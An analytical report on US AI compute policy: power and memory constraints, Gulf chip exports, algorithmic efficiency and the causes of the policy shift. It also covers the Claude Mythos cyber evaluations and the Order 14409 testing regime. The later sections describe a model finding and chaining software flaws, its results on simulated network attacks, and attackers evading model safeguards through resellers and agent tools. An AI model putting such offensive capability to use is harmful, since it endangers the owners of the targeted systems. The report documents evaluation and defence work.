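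US chip licences have determined how quickly the Gulf's data-centre campuses fill. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. With cooling, 35,000 such chips need about 90 megawatts, less than 2% of the power planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. The November 2026 rule restores licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so Washington will keep its control over the pace.

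American officials disagreed about how many chips to let companies export to the Gulf. Supporters of exports argued that the region would build data centres anyway and would turn to Huawei if it could not buy from NVIDIA. But Huawei makes few chips and has little to spare for export, which weakens that argument. A stronger argument is that the Gulf can provide power sooner than the crowded American grid, and that American companies would run much of the capacity.

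Critics feared that chips or access to them would reach China, where G42 had previously had close business ties. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied in 2025 that an inspector could visit the data centres and count the racks. Counting racks would reveal missing hardware, but not a Chinese customer using the chips remotely. The new rule covers such customers wherever the data centre is, but the operator still has to identify them.

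Critics also objected to letting a foreign government control a large share of advanced computing. A host country can demand better terms once the chips are installed, and American companies cannot easily move a gigawatt campus. Iran has since struck Amazon's sites, and the risk of further attacks is a stronger objection. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the worldwide expansion of computing, but could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Such a disruption would also affect the United States, where Gulf funds have invested heavily in AI companies and data centres.

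The Gulf's climate also makes cooling harder. Summer temperatures in Abu Dhabi can exceed 45°C, the maximum coolant temperature for Vera Rubin, so on the hottest days operators also need chillers or evaporative cooling. Evaporative cooling in the Gulf often uses desalinated water. Cheap energy makes both methods affordable, but a desalination plant gives attackers another target.

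## Which constraint limits AI most

The scarcest input is fairly clear in China and the Gulf, but people disagree about the United States. Executives, politicians and analysts commonly name electricity, and they are right about many individual sites. The case that electricity is the scarcest input nationally is weaker, and in 2026 a shortage of memory limited how many accelerators anyone could buy.

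### The case for electricity

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls access to power the binding constraint on American computing, and dates the problem to 2025. Its main evidence is that developers choose sites by "speed-to-power", or how soon a site can get electricity, much more than by the price of power or the availability of land. Developers of training sites, which need not be near users, have gone to states such as Louisiana and Mississippi that had almost no data centres before. In Memphis, xAI rented gas generators delivered by road because the grid would have taken too long, and paid far more for each unit of electricity than a large power plant charges. CSIS adds that the biggest cloud companies cannot get enough electricity for the chips they already own.

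Rated generating capacity in the United States has grown by 172 gigawatts since 2010, to 1,318 gigawatts, but CSIS argues that the new plants provide less dependable power than their ratings suggest. Much of the new capacity is wind and solar, while coal plants have closed. At peak demand, the grid operator PJM counts on 84% of a coal plant's rated capacity, 34% of an onshore wind farm's and 13% of a solar farm's, so replacing one gigawatt of coal takes about 6.5 gigawatts of solar. Counting only this dependable share, American capacity has not grown since 2010 and may have shrunk. CSIS concludes that every new gigawatt of data centres needs a new gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region.

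Site choice is limited evidence that power constrains AI more than chips do. A company receives the same number of chips whether it builds in Virginia or Louisiana, so chip supply cannot affect that choice even if it limits how much the company can build. Chips sitting idle for lack of power would be much better evidence, but CSIS does not estimate how many there are. The Memphis example supports both sides, since xAI needed power urgently but was able to buy it.

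### What a gigawatt costs

The main argument against the electricity claim is that chips cost far more than power, so a developer can afford to pay a high price for power that arrives sooner. Epoch AI has a cost model for a one-gigawatt American data centre that allows a check. It turns each purchase into a yearly cost with a capital recovery factor, the share of the price an owner must earn back each year to cover both the purchase and the cost of capital. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. With the $26 billion and $12 billion that Epoch AI gives for those two items:

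**servers and networks: $26 billion × 0.24 = $6.2 billion a year**

**buildings and utility works: $12 billion × 0.13 = $1.6 billion a year**

For electricity, the model assumes a PUE of 1.14, computers that draw 71% of their maximum on average, and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

**1 GW × 1.14 × 71% × 8,760 hours = 7.1 terawatt-hours a year, or $0.59 billion**

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts total running costs at $0.9 billion a year. About $0.3 billion of that is for everything except electricity.

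| Yearly cost of one gigawatt ($ billion) | Normal electricity price | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networks | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Buildings and utility works | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Electricity | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Other running costs | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **8.7** | **9.3** | **9.9** |
| Electricity's share | 7% | 13% | 18% |

Doubling the price of electricity raises the total by only 7%. Electricity's small share does not depend much on the model's assumptions. Epoch AI puts the yearly total at $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years, which makes electricity an even smaller share, and at $7 billion if it lasts seven years. However, the model assumes all power comes from the grid, and a site with its own turbines would cost more to build.

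Delays cost AI developers much more than expensive electricity does. Leaving servers idle for five weeks costs as much as powering them for a year. In late 2026 an NVIDIA B300 rented for $7.19 an hour, and a megawatt can run about 440 of them. An operator with idle B300s could therefore earn around $3,150 from a megawatt-hour that normally costs $83. This explains why developers care far more about getting power quickly than about its price.

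A high bid for turbines or transformers only moves the buyer up the queue. AI companies can gain a lot of electricity by outbidding other buyers, because AI uses only a few per cent of America's supply. They can gain much less high-bandwidth memory this way, because four chip designers already took 90% of it in 2025.

### Finding 100 gigawatts

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) examines whether the United States could have enough power for AI. It uses a deliberately high estimate that American AI will need 100 gigawatts in 2030, and adds up three main sources of power.

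| Source | Epoch AI's figure | Dependable supply in the US by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | Over 200 GW from two manufacturers, worldwide | 32–64 GW |
| Solar | 200 GW over five years | 40 GW |
| Cutting data centres' use at peak times | 76 GW | 76 GW |

The range for gas is a rough calculation from the essay's figures. American customers provided 20–40% of the turbine makers' revenue, and grid planners count on about 80% of a gas plant's rated capacity. CSIS cites forecasts with a similar range for new American gas plants, from nearly 30 to more than 70 gigawatts by 2030.

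The three sources total 148–180 gigawatts, well above the target. Without the third, the total is 72–104 gigawatts, and AI would need nearly all of it, leaving almost nothing for other new customers. The essay's optimistic conclusion therefore depends heavily on data centres agreeing to use less power at peak times. The 76-gigawatt estimate for this third source comes from a study in which data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, through partial reductions spread over about 85 hours.

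CSIS and Epoch AI disagree mostly about the hours of peak demand. CSIS plans for those hours, when the grid has no spare capacity, while Epoch AI points out that the grid has plenty for the rest of the year. Google has agreed to reduce its electricity use at peak times in Indiana and Tennessee. But when PJM proposed making such cuts compulsory if too few data centres volunteered, technology companies and utilities objected. Epoch AI concedes that the study may be too optimistic, and nobody has tried such cuts on anything like the scale the study assumes.

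The forecast for gas has also become harder to meet. The wait for a large turbine is six years, so one ordered now would arrive after 2030. Smaller turbines based on jet engines can be running 18–24 months after the order, though they can cost over 50% more. AI companies can afford that premium. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) notes that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into service in 122 days.

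Epoch AI expected power problems to add months, not years, to construction. Fortune (2026) quotes a more pessimistic forecast that 50–60% of data-centre projects will be delayed. It also reports that some developers may have to accept connections that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained, the arrangement Epoch AI hoped for. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) takes a position between the two, arguing that America has the electricity for its data centres but struggles to deliver it.

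### Telling the limits apart

The three most useful signs are chips in storage, powered halls with empty racks, and a sharp rise in the price of one input.

| Sign | Likely limit | Evidence so far | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered chips that nobody has switched on | Power, cooling or buildings | CSIS reports it at large cloud companies, without a number | Some stock is always in transit or awaiting installation |
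| Powered halls with empty racks | Chips | No public count | New halls fill in stages |
| One input's price rising fastest | That input | Contract prices for DRAM roughly tripled in six months of 2026 | Buyers may be hoarding |

Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest also rose, by 76% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Ostrovsky. The market monitor attributed at most a quarter of that increase to data centres. Prices are therefore stronger evidence for memory than for power as the main shortage of 2026. That evidence is incomplete, because a developer without a grid connection cannot simply buy one at the market price.

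Careful planning also hides which constraint is binding. A company that does not expect power until 2028 will not order chips for 2027, so it may be short of electricity yet have no idle accelerators. How operators treat old chips may be better evidence. An operator short of power benefits from scrapping an old accelerator and giving its electricity to a newer one that does more work per watt, while an operator short of chips but with power available benefits from running both. Companies that retire working hardware early are therefore probably short of power.

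The answer also changes with time. Packaging was tightest in late 2024 and memory in 2025, and power may come next. The computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while their energy efficiency has improved by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If total capacity grows at the same pace, its need for power grows by:

**2.5 ÷ 1.4 = about 1.8 times a year**

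The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2025. At that rate of growth, it would have about 170 by the end of 2028, with over 120 in the United States if it kept its 72% share. That would exceed Epoch AI's high estimate for 2030 two years early. Growth will probably slow before then, and the memory shortage is already slowing it. New memory factories would end that shortage, so the electricity problem could get worse just as the chip problem improves. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* forecasts much slower growth, with AI-focused data centres only tripling their power use by 2030.

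The main constraint also varies by country, with China short of chips and Ireland short of grid connections. After touring China's AI industry, the founder of the media company Tech Buzz China told Fortune (2025) that people there regard power for data centres as a "solved problem". She said she was no energy expert, but China's electricity output supports the claim. Epoch AI's essay argues, however, that even unlimited power would not make up for China's lack of good chips.

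Individual companies can also escape a worldwide shortage for a while by taking a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). Fourfold annual growth cannot continue for long. If a group of developers had 40% of the world's compute and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it within two years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip factories and power supplies allowed.

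Money could run out before the other resources AI needs, since the five largest cloud companies were on course to spend more on equipment and buildings in late 2026 than their businesses brought in. But an Epoch AI study of Anthropic's expansion found that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

### When methods improve

Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. Models soon get nearly full marks on any one benchmark, or standard test, which makes it hard to compare models released years apart. The researchers therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, by fitting 1,324 scores to one equation:

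**score = σ(slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))**

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%, with a different slope for each benchmark. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. With every model on the same scale, the researchers could compare how much compute equally capable models needed in different years. They found that the requirement fell about sixfold a year, faster than earlier studies had found. A single number for capability is a simplification. Claude models, for example, are better at coding than the equation predicts.

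If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, a training run that occupies 100,000 H100s for a month would need about 2,800 two years later. Rules that set a fixed limit on hardware would weaken just as quickly. After two years of such gains, a Chinese company using the 760 or so H100s it can rent abroad without a licence could match a run of 10²⁶ operations in little more than three months instead of ten years, if it had the new methods.

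Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), reporting that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which would have put them below the main reporting threshold in Order 14110. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls this bad news for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters.

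The size of a country's largest data centre is a poor measure of its AI capability. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs a site of one or two hundred megawatts for about a month, and several countries that could never host a ten-gigawatt campus could manage that.

The final training run, though, takes less than a quarter of the compute used for research and development at OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Ostrovsky. The rest goes to experiments, failures and unreleased models. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100 hours. Even at the rental price of the much faster B300, those hours would cost about $500 million, a twentieth of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

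Better methods may themselves depend on more hardware, because researchers need it to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. It measures ability by time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete, based on how long the task takes a human. In the model, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute's growth rate halved, a time horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every eight. If methods improved independently of hardware, the slowdown would be much smaller.

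Their model rules out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development through software alone. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, allows AI to do research but still finds that hardware matters. The post uses a formula in which progress depends on both labour and compute:

**software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

If AI multiplied a company's research labour by ten and its compute stayed the same, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. With ten times the compute as well, it would be ten times as fast. These figures depend on assumed exponents for labour and compute, but it seems right that a company with many capable AI researchers and too few chips will have more ideas than it can test.

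### Rivals with the same methods

Methods are also easier to copy than power plants or chip factories. They spread through research papers, open models and staff who change employers. If two countries both learn to train a model with a sixth of the compute, the one with more hardware is still ahead by the same proportion.

The size of that lead can be expressed in time. Since 2022 the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China. If China shared every new method at once and its compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the time it needed to reach America's present level would be:

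**ln(7.2) ÷ ln(6 × 2.5) = 0.73 years, or about nine months**

The United States would have advanced further by then, so the gap would persist. The calculation treats all compute in each country as if one developer used it, but it shows why a large difference in hardware can look like a small difference in model quality. Whether nine months matters depends on how fast AI is changing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the time to set the terms of the competition is limited, though Anthropic benefits from limits on its Chinese rivals.

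Some methods give a bigger advantage to the side with more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the design it replaced. In very small training runs, of about 10¹⁵ operations, switching to the transformer was equivalent to having six times as much compute. The gain rose to 28 times at 10¹⁷ operations, and the researchers projected a gain of 91 times for a run the size of the one in which the transformer first appeared. A country limited to small runs would have gained much less from the same invention.

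The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is evidence that ingenuity can still bring a company to the frontier despite limits on its hardware. According to Epoch AI, its final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800s, chips that NVIDIA had slowed to comply with export controls. That is about 4% of the chip time in the example above, although the figure again leaves out earlier experiments.

Even with better methods, a finished model also needs hardware, because every copy in use occupies chips and draws power. The IEA reports that the electricity needed for each AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy, yet total consumption keeps rising because people use AI more and give it longer tasks. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million AI agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. If that memory were divided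 between countries as compute has been since 2022, the United States could run 24–123 million frontier agents and China 3–17 million. Even with an equally good model, China would have about a seventh as many agents for research or network defence.

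## Why the emphasis shifted

Companies and utilities ordinarily deal with shortages of chips and power. US security policy covered chips by 2022 and added electricity and building sites in October 2024, when President Biden signed NSM-25. There are five common explanations: officials had learned that AI models improve with compute, rivalry with China had sharpened, data centres had outgrown the grid, AI companies wanted support, or a new president changed course. Dates can rule out explanations that rely on events after the shift. A cause that had existed for years cannot alone explain why policy changed when it did.

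| Possible cause | Early sign of it | Timing against NSM-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Models improve with compute | Scaling research, January 2020 | Nearly five years before |
| Rivalry with China | Chip export controls, October 2022 | Two years before |
| Strain on the grid | Jump in PJM's capacity price, July 2024 | Three months before |
| Company lobbying for power | White House meeting, September 2024 | Six weeks before |
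| Change of president | Inauguration, 20 January 2025 | Three months after |

### Compute and China

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each one predicted the next word of a text. The error fell along a smooth curve as compute rose:

**prediction error ∝ compute^−0.05**

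Increasing compute tenfold cut the error by about 11%. This relationship held across a very wide range of sizes, so a company could estimate what a larger training run would achieve before paying for it.

The White House had accepted the link between compute and AI capability by October 2023, but Executive Order 14110 treated compute mainly as a sign of risk and did not aim to increase the country's supply. The research explains why governments began to measure compute, but not why they began to worry about electricity a year later.

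Growth explains more of that. The compute used for the most capable models rises about fivefold a year, while chips become about 40% more energy-efficient. If training runs stayed the same length, the power each one needed would grow by:

**5 ÷ 1.4 = about 3.6 times a year**

At that rate, a run that drew 10 megawatts in one year would need about 130 megawatts two years later and 460 the year after that. Actual power demand grew more slowly because developers also trained for longer. Even so, AI's power demand could go from negligible to difficult to supply within a few years, without any new discovery about scaling.

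Rivalry with China also began too early to explain the timing of the shift. In 2021 the NSCAI called for a two-generation lead in chips, and Washington restricted chip sales to China the following year. China has generated more electricity than the United States since about 2011. DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that most alarmed Americans, came too late to explain the shift, since it was released on 20 January 2025, six days after Biden signed Executive Order 14141.

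China matters largely because competition with it turned an industrial problem into a security problem. Without such a rivalry, governments seem to treat a strained grid as a matter of energy policy. Data centres use a much larger share of Ireland's electricity than of America's, but Ireland is not competing with a great power over AI, and its electricity regulator handled the shortage with rules for grid connections.

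### The grid and the companies

The grid's problems became hard to ignore in the summer of 2024. In July, PJM's capacity auction price rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day, and 60 data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid at once. In September, the Biden administration set up a task force on data centres for AI.

The White House statement issued with NSM-25 combines several of the explanations. It called leadership in the most advanced models vital to national security and described growth in computing power as one of the most pressing needs. It also said that AI data centres would require faster construction of transmission lines and clean power plants. It warned that the United States had lost other critical technologies to foreign countries for lack of public support, but did not name China.

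AI companies were making similar arguments at the time. Their executives met officials at the White House on 12 September 2024, the day the administration announced the task force. That month OpenAI also made the case to the administration for data centres of five gigawatts each, nearly five times the computing load of today's largest site.

The companies became more specific after Trump took office and asked for proposals for his AI Action Plan:

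- **March 2025:** Anthropic's submission called for an additional 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027.
- **July 2025:** Anthropic's *Build AI in America* forecast that training a single frontier model would take two gigawatts in 2027 and five in 2028.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI urged the White House to aim for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year. It also asked for a tax credit for chip factories to cover AI data centres.

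OpenAI supported its request by comparing the 429 gigawatts China added in 2024 with America's 51. The comparison exaggerates the gap in dependable power, because most of China's new capacity was solar and wind.

Companies that want public support have a reason to make high forecasts. Anthropic's target of 50 gigawatts was well above Epoch AI's forecast of up to 30 gigawatts in total for late 2027, but it was not absurd. If power use by AI data centres grew 1.8-fold a year, the United States would add almost 50 gigawatts in 2026 and 2027. The forecast for single models looks weaker, since a site of one or two hundred megawatts could have trained most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

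The timing fits lobbying and a real shortage equally well, because companies would ask for power when they began to run short. Lobbying cannot explain the earlier controls on chips, which reduced American chip designers' sales. The companies also did not get everything they wanted. Order 14141 made developers on federal land pay for clean power and transmission lines, and Trump later relaxed chip controls, although Anthropic's March 2025 submission had also called for tighter ones. Lobbying probably influenced the kind of help the government offered more than its decision that power mattered.

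### What the change of president explains

Trump took office three months after NSM-25, so his election cannot have started the shift, but it does explain why federal sites lost their clean-power and model-testing conditions. A Democratic successor to Biden would probably have continued building and kept more of those conditions.

The new meaning of "bias" also dates from Trump's return. In July 2025 he signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the order told agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. NSPM-11 uses "bias" in this ideological sense for military and intelligence AI. The White House fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), lists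 the July order among Trump's earlier actions.

Rules against political bias do little about a model that discriminates against women, since it may express no political opinion. Rules against discrimination likewise do little about a chatbot that slants its answers about immigration, since it may treat every user alike.

The most plausible explanation is that several causes combined. Scaling and rivalry had already made compute a strategic asset, and the strain on the grid in 2024 made electricity a strategic concern too. Companies pressed for help getting it, and the change of president determined the conditions attached to that help. The dates support this order of events, but they cannot show how much each cause contributed.

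### What Mythos could do

Cyber risk returned to the centre of US policy in April 2026 because of one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all of them without human guidance.

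One flaw, which let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it, had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

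Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

A company has an interest in describing its product as powerful, so independent tests matter here. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One of its two kinds of test was "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

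The other kind imitates a whole attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to seize, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model. It failed at "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial equipment. A newer version of Mythos solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

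These simulated networks had no defenders watching them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but the Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The tests also link cyber risk to computing capacity. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. At the prices Anthropic set for participants, $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, one full attempt would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. Attackers with more compute can make more and longer attempts, though defenders can use the same compute to look for flaws first.

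### Order 14409

Within a month the government had widened its testing of new models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and describes them as a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. The change in practice was smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which does the testing, is the former AI Safety Institute, renamed by the administration in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, it had largely kept its original work of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

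On 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

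Developers can choose to take part in a process with three stages:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development is likely to be covered.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer then releases it to "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, so public release may be later still. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it because he was concerned it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The final order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of models.

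Order 14409 also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Without coordination, several organisations may scan the same program while nobody scans another, and a small hospital may not know which of a hundred repairs is urgent. Federal prosecutors were to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that some of these tasks resemble those in Order 14110. However, models are now selected by testing what they can do, whereas Order 14110 used a compute threshold that became outdated as training methods improved. A capability test avoids that problem but can only be run once the model exists. The criteria are also secret, so a developer may not know beforehand whether a model will qualify, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

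The Congressional Research Service sees a broader move from AI safety, which includes keeping models aligned with human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. Order 14409's tests cover only cyber abilities. CAISI still tests for biological and chemical risks, but the new process does not cover discrimination.

### Voluntary in name

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and before the classified tests existed, the Commerce Department used its separate export-control powers to tell Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version. The Brennan Center attributes this to an apparent tip from another company that foreign adversaries could get around the models' safeguards. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, the directive forced both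 models out of public access (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026).

On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to Stratfor, OpenAI said this should not become the normal way to release models. The same day, Anthropic said Commerce had cleared Mythos 5 for a small set of approved organisations. OpenAI received permission for a broad launch in early July. By October, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to security professionals who qualified.

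Other parts of the order have moved more conventionally. The White House (2026) announced in July that the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, had begun to receive and rank software flaws, but did not say how many it had handled or repaired. Officials finished the framework for testing models by 3 August, close to the deadline, but disclosed nothing about its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

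Critics from different political camps describe the result in similar terms. The Center for American Progress calls it de facto licensing without authority from Congress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally favourable to technology companies, describes an involuntary system of advance approval. Their description fits what happened in June better than the order's text does, because a company that has watched the government remove a rival's product is not entirely free to refuse a request.

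The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The federation proposes that government-funded research centres with security clearance check the tests, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. This would take some time but would not reveal the tests.

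### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

Within months, the danger that Mythos had demonstrated in tests began to appear in ordinary incidents. In June the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months. On 3 November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), predicted an unprecedented rise in incidents, according to Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Linux's maintainers alone had repaired more than a thousand flaws in the previous month, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

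Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using software first built for testing defences. The software lets AI agents carry out an attack, and runs on cheap open models or on commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that private security companies were also tracking a rise. According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

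AI made the attacks that the NCSC described in November faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attacks used no new weaknesses and AI gave attackers no new abilities. In December the agency turned to the most advanced models, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that their progress changes the risk for every organisation.

Open models that attackers already have limit what Order 14409 can achieve. Delaying the release of an American company's model gives defenders time to repair software, but neither a delay nor export controls on chips can remove those open models.

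### The cost of a race to build

The critics' strongest charge is that a race for capacity makes every safeguard look like a delay. They can cite several examples from Trump's orders, including the removal of model tests as a condition of using federal land and the shorter review period in Order 14409. McDermott notes that in December 2025 Trump also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Brennan Center adds that CISA, which must help run the new tests, has lost a third of its staff.

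The loss is clearest in civil liberties. EPIC says NSPM-11 has nothing comparable to NSM-25's framework of banned uses and minimum safeguards. It also objects that the new memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of American citizens, although constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the United States. The change came as use of AI was growing; the month before, the Defense Department had announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks.

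It is harder to show that the building programme caused these losses. Biden's NSM-25 and Order 14141 promoted data centres while keeping tests and other safeguards, so a government can pursue both. Trump ordered a review of Biden's AI rules in January 2025, six months before his own permitting order. The White House replaced NSM-25 more to speed up the use of AI than to speed up the building of data centres. Capacity therefore became a security concern alongside misuse and cyber risk, while most of the work on discrimination and civil liberties ended for other political reasons.

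Supporters of building reply that a country without capacity cannot set terms for AI or test it. Anthropic made a related argument when it announced Mythos, calling the model's cyber abilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead. In June, Washington was able to restrict Mythos and GPT-5.6 because both developers are American, which supports the point about setting terms. Chip licences similarly let it set conditions for data centres in the Gulf. Using that power too freely is risky, however. Stratfor warns that limits on American models could help Chinese competitors win foreign customers.

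The point about testing is weaker, because Britain produced some of the best public evidence on Mythos even though an American company, Anthropic, had trained the model. The testing required skilled staff and Anthropic's permission, but not a gigawatt data-centre campus. Ten full attempts at The Last Ones would have cost at most $125,000 at Anthropic's prices. However, Britain could not have ordered Anthropic to withhold the model from the rest of the world.
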